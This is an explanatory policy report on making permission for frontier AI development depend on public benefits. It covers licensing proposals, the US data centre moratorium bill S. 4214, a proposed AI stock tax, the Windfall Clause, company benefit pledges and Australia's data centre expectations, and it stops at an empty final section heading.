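# Making permission for frontier AI development conditional on public benefits

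## What a benefit condition is

A benefit condition is a term that makes getting or keeping a permission depend on delivering something to the public. Applied to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), it would let a company build or run its systems only while the public receives money, access, jobs or computing power. Governments already attach comparable terms to broadcasting licences, medicines and seabed mining. No known law attaches them to the development of frontier AI, though some proposals and some permissions in neighbouring fields come close.

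Suppose a law requires a developer to give public hospitals a fixed amount of free use of its current model before it can train the next one. The developer signs a supply contract with the hospitals, a regulator checks the contract and grants a training licence, and training begins. If the hospitals then receive less than the agreed amount, the regulator can suspend the licence, and training has to stop.

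### The five parts

Every benefit condition has five parts: a permission that the state withholds, a benefit owed, a recipient, a form of proof and a penalty. A weak choice on any one of them can make the other four ineffective.

The permission is usually a licence, which a public authority grants and without which an activity is unlawful. For AI, the state could withhold a licence to train a model, release it, build a data centre or export chips. A regulator who acts at training has to set the benefit condition before anyone knows what the model can do. By release, testers know more, but the developer has spent its money and may have used the model internally for months. Data centres are hard to hide, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents a US moratorium bill that would apply when they are built. But the firm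 that builds a data centre is often not the one that trains models in it. Export licences for chips apply only to sales to foreign buyers.

The benefit in the hospital example is an access obligation, which is a duty to supply a product to specified users, often at a set price (here, zero). Such a duty is easy to draft badly. A contract for "free use" that does not name the model lets the developer supply its oldest one. A fixed number of queries also costs the developer less each year if the price of running AI keeps falling, while a fixed share of its computing capacity would grow with the business. The law may also add very little if the developer already gives hospitals free accounts to win customers. The part of a benefit that would not have happened without the condition is called its additionality.

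Hospitals make good recipients because, unlike the public at large, they know what they should receive and can complain if it doesn't arrive. But a hospital with poor computers and no trained staff may get nothing from a generous allowance, even though the developer has met its quota.

That gap also affects what can be proved. A regulator can cheaply check usage logs to see how many queries the hospitals sent, but the logs do not show whether any patient did better. Proving better outcomes would require a comparison with similar hospitals that lack the model, which takes time and money. The developer could also fairly object that it does not control how doctors work.

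If the fine is smaller than the cost of providing the free use, the developer saves money by paying the fine. Withdrawing the licence is a much larger penalty, because the developer loses the licence value, meaning the future profit that depends on keeping the permission. If the licence is worth $10 billion, even a 1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100 million, which is more than a $50 million bill for hospital use. The threat works only if the developer believes that the regulator would carry it out.

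### What it is easily confused with

Several other instruments can give the same hospitals the same free model, or appear to. The table applies each one to the example.

| Instrument | What it means | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit condition | Permission depends on delivering something to the public | Without free hospital use, the developer may not train its next model |
| Benefit test | The developer must show that a product does more good than harm, whoever receives the good | The developer shows that the model helps more patients than it harms, then charges hospitals full price |
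| Benefit-sharing | Passing part of the money, access or capability gained to people who would not otherwise receive it | Hospitals get free use, for whatever reason |
| Safety licence | Permission depends on meeting safety standards | The developer shows that the model is safe and owes hospitals nothing |
| Levy | A compulsory payment that does not decide whether the activity is allowed | The developer pays a tax that funds hospitals, and may train even while it disputes the bill |
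| Voluntary pledge | A promise with no permission behind it | The developer announces free use and can end it next year |

The benefit test is the term most easily confused with a benefit condition, because both make a company's permission depend on benefit. Medicines regulators apply a benefit test when they require proof that a drug works, but a drug can pass and still be too expensive for most of the people it would help. Benefit-sharing is a result, and a benefit condition is one way to achieve it.

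A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 is a clear case of a safety licence. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the same bill as a permit system for work on advanced AI, under which laboratories would open their data centres and other infrastructure to the department. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers monitoring, the removal of dangerous capabilities and prison terms of up to 20 years, but does not mention any benefit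 that a permit-holder would owe the public.

Most of the industry's promises of public benefit are voluntary pledges. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, points out that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter and that Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure AI benefits everyone. Neither company loses a permission if it falls short. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), warns that treating voluntary commitments as a permanent solution leaves no enforceable accountability. A benefit condition would make some accountability enforceable, but it would require a regulator strong enough to refuse permission.

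### Licensing proposals from 2023

The idea of requiring permission for frontier AI development entered the policy debate on safety grounds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, starts from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in training, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is out, and capabilities spread quickly to others. The paper sets out responses ranging from voluntary certification to a supervisory authority that punishes violations, and licensing is the most preventive of these responses.

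A deployment licence would require a developer to show that it meets specified safety standards before releasing a model widely, and to keep meeting them afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm, because thieves can steal a model before release and a developer can make heavy use of a model it never releases. They therefore also considered a development licence, which could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, where other regulation looks inadequate, and thought that licensing 2023 models could burden developers more than the risk justified.

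They also worried that regulation could strengthen the firms already in the market, and that a regulator that knows less than the companies it supervises could be open to capture. Capture means bending a rule or regulator to serve a private or political interest instead of the public. Both risks grow if the regulator must also negotiate free use for hospitals.

In this scheme, the developer's only duty to the public is safety. Anderljung and colleagues do say in a footnote that a decision to deploy should weigh both the system's risks and the good it could do if deployed responsibly. This is the beginning of a benefit test, but gains to paying customers would count in full, and the developer would have no duty to pass any of them on.

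Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, reverse the usual presumption: a high-risk system would be unlawful until its provider had justified it. Their subject is high-risk uses such as hiring, policing and education, whatever the size of the model. Before putting a system on the market, the provider would have to show that it meets requirements for:

- security
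- non-discrimination
- accuracy
- appropriateness
- correctability

Public benefit is not on the list, but it comes in through the purpose of the system. Researchers found that people who searched the web for information on Parkinson's disease tended to move the mouse with slight tremors that only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license health care providers to draw that inference for early diagnosis, and would probably refuse anyone who could not show a personal or public health rationale. This again resembles a benefit test, applied here to each use, though a licensed clinic could keep everything it earned from the tool.

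Part of the case for checking in advance rests on Italy's experience in 2023, when the data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT. Many users had come to depend on these systems and were distressed to lose them, so both leaving the systems up and taking them down did harm. Benefit conditions could create the same problem. If the hospital condition applied to running the current model, a suspension would cut off the hospitals along with everyone else. The example avoids this by tying the condition to training the next model, which is a strong argument for designing it that way.

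In the United States, licences for AI also face a free-speech objection. Malgieri and Pasquale answer that licensing resembles the permits cities require for parades, which balance the marchers' rights against the need for safe and orderly streets. This comparison supports a safety licence more than a benefit condition, because public order may justify making marchers apply for a permit but hardly justifies making them pay for a public benefit such as a hospital.

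### What the public could receive

Ideas about what the benefit could be come from a separate literature, mostly about sharing AI's benefits between countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues sort the options into three kinds, all of which would also suit a domestic condition.

Sharing resources means passing on the inputs to AI: data, computing power, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. A hospital system with enough engineers could use these to build its own diagnostic tools. Sharing access to systems means supplying finished models through applications, interfaces that other software can call, or open-source releases. This is the quickest of the three to deliver, but it leaves recipients dependent on the supplier unless the models are open-source. Sharing financial proceeds means handing over part of company profits or tax revenue, for instance through cash transfers, equity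 in AI companies or a global development fund. Money is the most flexible of the three because recipients can spend it on what they need, such as more nurses for an understaffed hospital.

Dennis and colleagues also list five ways sharing can go wrong. First, it may be redundant because markets would spread the benefits anyway. This is the additionality problem on a global scale, and they note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries. Sharing may also be intractable because the main actors' interests conflict, it may put dangerous capabilities into more hands, and the strategic aims of leading states may limit it. Finally, powerful states may use it to coerce weaker ones.

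One suggestion reverses the benefit condition. States could make access to AI's benefits depend on the recipient's compliance with safety protocols, as a reason to join international agreements. The recipient would then have to meet the condition, whereas in the hospital example the developer does. A treaty could use both kinds of condition, and its drafters would need to keep track of which obligations each party has, and to whom.

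*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published at Oxford by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues in December 2025, defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, under conditions of safety. It has three pillars: spreading the economic gains more widely, passing on technology along with the skills and institutions to use it, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading (non-proliferation). The first two largely match the money and resources that Dennis and colleagues describe. The third restricts what anyone may hand over. This matters most for access obligations, because a regulator that requires a developer to give thousands of institutions free use of its best model also creates thousands of new places from which someone could misuse it.

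### Frontier licensing in late 2026

Neither the US, the EU nor the UK requires a general licence to train or release a frontier model. In the US, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order rules out mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Practice may be stricter than the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the administration had not published the framework when he wrote in October. Mills (2026), in *US AI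 Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft of the EU's AI Act that Malgieri and Pasquale examined requires providers of listed high-risk systems to carry out a conformity assessment before sale. The final Act of 2024 adds duties for general-purpose models but does not require a licence to train or release them. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation,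 Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The ten gaps the committee lists include the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Until Parliament creates such a power, the UK has no permission to release frontier models that it could make conditional on public benefits.

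## A US bill to halt data centres until AI's gains are shared

On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4214. The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws on the safety of AI products, the sharing of AI's gains and the effects of data centres on the places around them. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the halt as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up".

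### What would stop

Section 3(a) of the bill defines an AI data centre as all the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control, so a company could not avoid the bill by dividing a campus among its subsidiaries. A site is covered if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It is also covered, whatever its use, if its capacity is above 20 megawatts (roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes) and it has either liquid cooling or racks that can each draw at least 20 kilowatts. Inspectors could check these physical features without finding out what the computers are doing, but the test would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

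Under section 3(b), nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site from the day the bill became law, so work on half-finished buildings would have to stop. The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. Server racks are part of a data centre under section 3(a), so replacing old chips with faster ones may count as an upgrade. If it does, the halt would roughly freeze the country's AI computing power; otherwise, developers could keep adding computing power in their existing buildings.

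Existing sites would keep running in either case, and developers could still use them to train and release models. The bill would withhold permission to expand, so an established developer with large data centres would suffer less than a newcomer with none.

### The laws that would have to pass first

The halt could end only after Congress had enacted one or more laws that "ensure" a long list of results:

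- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- The economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers, "not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech companies". This has to include policies that prevent job displacement, and the people of the United States have to receive a share of the wealth that those companies generate.
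- Data centres built after the halt do not raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They get no government subsidy, they create union jobs at prevailing wages, and the communities they affect can approve or reject them.

The demand for approval before release amounts to a safety licence. The demand about workers and wealth, in section 3(b)(1)(B), brings the bill close to a benefit condition, but it leaves nearly every term undefined. "Big Tech companies" could mean the firms that train models, the firms that rent out computing power, the chip-makers or all of them. The bill sets no amount, so a law that gave the public 1 percent of profits and a law that gave it half of the companies' stock would both count as sharing the wealth. It also sets no baseline, so a future Congress could count the taxes that these companies already pay, and the clause would then add nothing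 to them. Preventing job displacement could mean that nobody loses a job to AI, which no statute can ensure, or it could be read loosely enough that a retraining programme would satisfy it.

Congress alone would decide whether its laws were good enough to end the halt. Section 3(b)(2) also requires one of the new laws to expressly terminate the moratorium, and no agency or court has to certify anything beforehand. Even a generous wealth-sharing law would leave the halt in place if it lacked a termination clause. Because one Congress cannot bind the next, a later law could also end the halt without sharing any of AI's gains.

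The clause would still have some force, because the bill changes what happens when Congress does nothing. Construction now goes ahead, which suits the industry. Under S. 4214, the sites would stay closed until Congress passed a new law. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators could block that law while holding out for a better deal.

No single company could satisfy the condition, because the duty falls on Congress. Even a developer that handed half its stock to a public fund, built its own power station and hired only union labour could not start building a data centre. A rival that had offered nothing would face the same ban, and the same law would lift it for both. In the hospital example, a developer earns its licence by signing a supply contract and keeps it by delivering. Under S. 4214, a company's best move is to lobby, and the cheapest outcome to lobby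 for is a weak sharing law or an outright repeal.

### Reports, inspections and exports

The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre. It would cover the site's water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals, noise, financial vehicles, land and utility agreements, wages, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs created. It would also include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Residents could use the reports to judge many of the promises made about a local data centre. But the reports would not measure how much wealth had reached the public or how many people elsewhere had lost work to AI, so Congress would need other evidence on the gains clause.

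To check the information, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. Denying future permits is the only sanction in the bill, which contains no fines or prison terms.

Section 4 extends the conditions abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without laws "comparable" to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would start on the day of enactment, when the United States would have no such laws. Read literally, the bill would require an ally to approve AI products before release, protect its workers from displacement and share AI companies' wealth before it could buy American hardware, while American data centres kept running with the hardware they had. Senator Bernie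 Sanders's office defends the ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build a dangerous AI. The ban would also make it harder for companies to respond to a US halt by building overseas, except in countries that can make enough of their own chips.

### Support, and the position in December 2026

When Sanders introduced the bill, the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), on 24 June with nine cosponsors. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration as the House energy committee prepared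 to vote on data centre legislation. At the end of August, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed no Senate action on S. 4214 beyond its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it.

The November midterm elections improved the bill's prospects. Data centres were a major issue in the campaign, and Democrats won both chambers, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for the bill's passage. The group included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. That month Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urged his party to act on a data centre moratorium before losing its majority, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data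 center moratorium?* (2026) reports.

Hawley's support covers only part of S. 4214. He objects that households pay for the industry's electricity, and a bill he cosponsored in February would require data centres to have their own power source. Matt Hasan, an economist interviewed by Newsweek, agrees that AI companies should not pass those costs on, but calls a nationwide moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response". He would rather charge developers for the extra generation and transmission they need. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a bill along these lines. It stalled in the Senate, though President Trump had said he would sign it. Efforts to limit household electricity bills have therefore drawn more bipartisan support than a halt on data centres until AI's wealth is shared.

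As of December 2026, S. 4214 is still a proposal. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Even with Democratic majorities, the bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate. It would also need either the signature of a president whose administration has promoted data centre construction or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

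### A pause that depends on safety alone

Sanders took a different approach in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the safety licence he proposed with Representative Greg Casar, which does not require wealth to be shared. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced on 3 September that the bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules and a working process for reviewing models.

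This pause would stop the development of advanced models, not just the construction of buildings, so it would bind a developer that already has all the computing power it needs. It would also be easier to end, because an agency could write rules and open a review process without waiting for Congress to decide how to divide the industry's wealth. A developer could then submit its model for approval. The penalties are much heavier than in S. 4214. Individuals would face prison terms, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

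By September Sanders had already put his demand for a share of the money into separate legislation that withholds no permission.

### A tax paid in stock

The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced on 18 June, would give the public a half stake in each of the largest AI companies. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. This is a levy rather than a condition of permission, because a company could keep training models whether or not it had paid.

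According to the sponsor's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and companies that reached the threshold later would owe it within 90 days of reaching it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026; the payment is in fact yearly) explains that companies would pay the tax by issuing new shares to the government. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Its existing owners would then hold half of the company instead of all of it, and the company would pay no cash.

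The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders estimates that value at $7 trillion, which would make the payout $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Unless the companies kept growing, cheques of that size would use up nearly all the money and leave little for the health care, education and housing that the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary also mentions. The summary adds that if the companies shrink, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is hard to accept, since a fund that owns half of a company loses half of any fall in its value, and the cheques would shrink too.

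The tax would be easier to enforce than anything in S. 4214. Companies that underpaid would face penalties. Anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI services or equipment would have to report the purchase to the tax authority, which could compare the reports with what the sellers declared. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same.

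Critics doubt that this would be enough. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, expected the tax to push AI companies offshore and weaken those that stayed. Reason points out that the tax would reach well beyond the AI laboratories, to firms such as Tesla, Nvidia and Dell, and that the $7 trillion estimate rests on share prices the tax would probably depress. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, but with $1 million more it would owe a half stake in itself, which gives companies a strong reason to stay small or sell themselves before reaching the threshold. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control, but said the broader idea of a public share in AI profits has supporters inside the industry. The bill will lapse in January along with S. 4214.

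### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a much gentler schedule. AI companies would commit, long before they are rich, to give away part of any extremely large profits. Signing would be voluntary, but the commitment would then be legally binding. The amount owed would depend on a company's yearly profits as a share of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output. Above that, the rates would rise in steps, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket, as with income tax.

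The paper works through the case of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.41 trillion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The total is about $488 billion, just under 10 percent of the company's profits. Companies closer to today's sizes would pay very little. If world output were $110 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profits would owe 1 percent of the $90 billion above the trigger, or $900 million.

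O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing would be cheap because such profits were so unlikely in 2019. They gave the company a 1 percent chance of reaching $5 trillion, assumed that it would then pay the same sum every year forever, and discounted future payments at 10 percent a year. On these assumptions, the commitment would cost about $649 million in present value, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year. They also argued that because American courts judge a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time, a promise that will probably cost little is lawful even if it turns out to be very expensive. They compared it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and that later brought him more than $5 billion before tax.

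Both arguments weaken as success becomes more likely. If the chance of a windfall were 20 percent instead of 1 percent, with everything else unchanged, the same commitment would cost about $13 billion, and shareholders would have better grounds to object. The best time for companies to sign was therefore when success looked unlikely, but few people were asking them to then. Signing could also affect how hard developers race, since it makes winning less profitable.

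O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing such profits might well be better overall, but argue that a clause needs only the consent of individual firms and could send money across borders. They also suggest reducing what a company owes if its taxes and clause payments together became too heavy. They worry more about evasion, because a signatory might use contractual loopholes or creative accounting to keep its declared profits down. They concede that a clause could not by itself stop a firm determined to break its word.

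### Offers from companies and a hint from the president

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes it as a fund with a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies, which could pay returns directly to people whether or not they own any investments. It resembles Sanders's fund, and his summary cites it as a precedent. But it is a policy proposal and does not oblige OpenAI to hand over any shares. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has separately committed $1 billion to its grant-making.

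In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the stake worth nearly $50 billion. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline, but it doesn't have to. The formula can be read in two ways. If the company tripled in value, the board could add 8 percentage points when each step is half of the baseline, but only 4 when each step is measured from the one before.

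The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, including donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups of people. It ruled out spending the shares on lobbying or politics. The form also leaves outsiders with little to enforce. Experts told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that a limited liability company discloses less than a private foundation and, unlike a foundation, doesn't have to distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment each year. One of them, accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, said that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control. Anthropic does not, however, get an immediate tax deduction from the pledge, since it can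 claim one only when shares reach a public charity.

President Trump has been vaguer still. On 6 July he said that technology companies "making tremendous amounts of money" would make "a contribution to the people of our country". Chow (2026), in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, reports that he then turned to his Treasury Secretary, said "You know what I'm talking about", and declined to explain what form the contribution would take. He gave no amount and cited no law. A few weeks earlier, his administration's export order to Anthropic had forced the company to suspend worldwide access to its newest models. Chow does not report a connection between the two. Even so, it is hard for a company to refuse the president a contribution when the government can force it to suspend its products.

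### Permit or levy

A permit gives the state leverage before there are any profits to tax. Developers can lose money for years, during which a profits tax collects nothing from them. Once they are profitable, they may be rich enough to defeat the tax or mobile enough to avoid it. But every developer needs somewhere to run its computers before it earns anything, so a government that controls building permits can bargain at that point.

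This is a good argument against relying on a profits tax, but a much weaker one against a tax paid in stock, because share prices already include what investors expect a company to earn later. Sanders's fund would take its half of the stock even from a loss-making developer, as soon as sales were high enough. The Windfall Clause also secures a claim early, though only from companies that agree to it.

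Permits have a stronger advantage over taxes when the benefit is something other than money. Tax revenue could compensate a town for higher electricity bills, but it could not give the town the right to refuse a data centre. A government could also use tax revenue to buy hospitals access to a model at the market price, but not if the developer keeps the model for its own use. In that case, the government could secure access only by making it a condition of something the developer needs, such as a permit.

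The public can use its stock to secure some of these benefits by voting. Under Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint directors to company boards, with a mandate that covers worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Reason objects that directors who must put these goals ahead of profit will ruin the companies and therefore the fund. It seems at least as likely that the government will be too lenient with the companies, because sending every voter a yearly cheque from AI shares gives it a strong reason not to slow them down, even when a safety regulator thinks it should.

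The first argument for a levy is that it makes clear what a company owes. O'Keefe and colleagues list transparency first among desirable features, because an obligation that anyone can check avoids costly disputes. Anyone with a company's accounts could work out its bill from their table, but not from section 3(b)(1)(B) of S. 4214. A rate set by statute also gives officials less room to favour a friendly company or keep adding demands. Trump's unexplained "contribution" shows how much discretion officials can have when no statute sets the terms.

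A levy also lets useful work continue. Under S. 4214, the public could wait years for Congress to agree on a sharing law, and the bill would give it no share of AI's wealth in the meantime. The stock tax would start to fill its fund within about three months. How much this matters depends on one's view of the pace of AI. Sanders regards slower development as a benefit in itself, so the wait is part of his purpose. Someone who expects AI to bring better medicines soon would see each year of delay as a serious harm, including to patients.

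If the aim is to raise money, a levy works better than a permit, and collecting it in stock addresses most of the worry about acting too late. A permit is worth its drawbacks when the public wants something that only a particular developer can provide, and when that developer can meet the condition by its own efforts. S. 4214 has the drawbacks of a halt but gives no company a way to earn its release. Newsweek reports that Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, called for a statewide moratorium after visiting the planned site of an OpenAI data centre in August. The moratorium would lift for any project that does not raise water or electricity bills, does not pollute and involves no secret or specially favourable deals. These conditions mostly require builders to do no harm, but a builder could get its permit by meeting them, which S. 4214 does not allow. Australia also judges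 data centres one project at a time, and offers faster approval to those that serve the national interest.

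## Australia's faster approvals for data centres that serve the national interest

On 23 March 2026 the Australian government published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, which sets out what it wants from developers of large data centres in return for quicker treatment by federal regulators. The Expectations cover new and expanded sites, including cloud companies' campuses, buildings that rent space to other firms, and large AI computing centres. Small sites that a business runs for itself are exempt. The Expectations reward a developer for what it offers, which S. 4214 cannot do, but they are not a benefit condition because they withhold no permission.

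### The five expectations

1. Data centres should contribute to the national interest, "which includes Australia's national security and data sovereignty". Operators should protect sensitive data and work for the benefit of the economy and local communities.
2. New sites "should not place upward pressure on energy prices". Developers should secure additional clean power or storage, pay their share of grid costs and be able to cut their demand at peak times.
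3. Sites should use little water, and where possible not drinking water. Operators should pay their share of the infrastructure and report how much they use.
4. Operators should create secure, well-paid jobs and train local workers, including through apprenticeships.
5. Companies that supply computing power on a large scale should support local research, station engineers and researchers in Australia, and give start-ups, innovative small businesses, researchers and not-for-profits access to computing power "on favourable terms".

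Most of the energy and water terms require developers not to leave other people worse off. A household gains nothing when a data centre pays for its own power line, because nobody would have needed the line without the data centre. Apprenticeships and cheap computing power are more clearly benefits, because they give people something they would not otherwise have.

### A place in the queue

The government "will prioritise proposals most closely aligned with the expectations". Energy-intensive proposals that are not closely aligned "will not be prioritised by Commonwealth [federal] regulatory assessments". The Expectations create no new legal duty and give regulators no new ground for refusal, so a developer that ignores all five can still build if it passes the ordinary legal tests and is willing to wait. The Australian Government promises on a web page that development "only happens when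 it aligns with Australia's interest", but the Expectations cannot guarantee this.

If opening a data centre three months earlier is worth A$60 million to a developer, it should be willing to spend A$20 million on public benefits to get priority, but not A$100 million. Law firm A&O Shearman's guide *Data centre projects in Australia* calls alignment "a gating issue" and tells lenders to check it before they fund a project. A poorly aligned developer might therefore pay more to borrow, even though it has broken no rule. Another law firm's guide, Gilbert + Tobin's *AI infrastructure expectations*, advises developers to prepare as if they were bidding for a public contract.

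The federal government can speed up only its own decisions. According to Mallesons' *AI data centres in Australia*, these include approvals for foreign investment and for projects that could significantly affect nationally protected species or wetlands. The states and territories handle planning and most water supply questions, and their procedures differ. Gilbert + Tobin note that New South Wales treats large data centres as state significant developments, while Victoria usually sends major proposals to a minister. A locally owned project on land with no protected wildlife might need neither federal approval, in which case federal priority would help it very little.

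States also run their own fast tracks. New South Wales chose 15 projects, worth about A$51.9 billion, for faster treatment in March, and Victoria approved a A$1 billion project in 75 days. The federal government wants the states to build the Expectations into their procedures, but it cannot assume they will. The Victorian Government's *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (2026), published in September, has its own chapters on land, energy, water and local benefit.

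### Computing power "on favourable terms"

The expectation about computing power is most like the hospital example, because it would give particular groups a product they can use. It applies to hyperscalers (cloud companies on the scale of Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (newer firms that sell AI computing from rented data centre space).

The official text sets no quantity, price or duration for the computing power that providers are to supply. It names nobody to check that they supply it and contains no penalty if they do not. A provider could offer one university a 5 percent discount for a month, on old chips that its paying customers no longer want, and describe the terms as favourable. It could also cite the free credits that cloud companies already give start-ups, which would add nothing to what start-ups receive now.

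The policy's official text and the ministers' announcement differ on who should receive computing power. In the announcement, *An Australian approach to AI*, Ayres, Bowen and Charlton say that hyperscalers should make it available to start-ups "seeking to create Australian AI". A charity that wants to analyse its own data qualifies under the official text but not under this description.

The company that applies for approval may have no computing power to give, because its tenant often brings the chips. If the tenant is an AI company that needs all the chips for its own models, it is unclear whether the tenant counts as a provider of computing power.

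Priority also stops giving the government leverage once the regulator has made its decision. If the provider then gives start-ups nothing, the government cannot take back the faster review. It could treat the provider's next proposal less favourably, but this will not worry a provider that plans to build only once.

The government could enforce the promise only by writing it into an approval that remains in effect. Foreign investment approvals are one candidate, because A&O Shearman reports that the Treasury already attaches conditions to them, mostly restrictions on access to data. A condition might specify what the company owes, such as reserving 2 percent of a 360-megawatt data centre, or about 7 megawatts, for researchers for ten years and charging them only the running cost.

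In November, the Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended reserving some computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. A reservation would help start-ups that cannot find enough chips, but it would do less for those that cannot afford them unless the government also set a price. Some local technology companies want more than access to foreign firms' machines. They urged a Senate committee to support AI built in Australia, even if the government had to bypass free trade agreements to buy from local suppliers, Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*.

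### Responses, and the case of Western Downs

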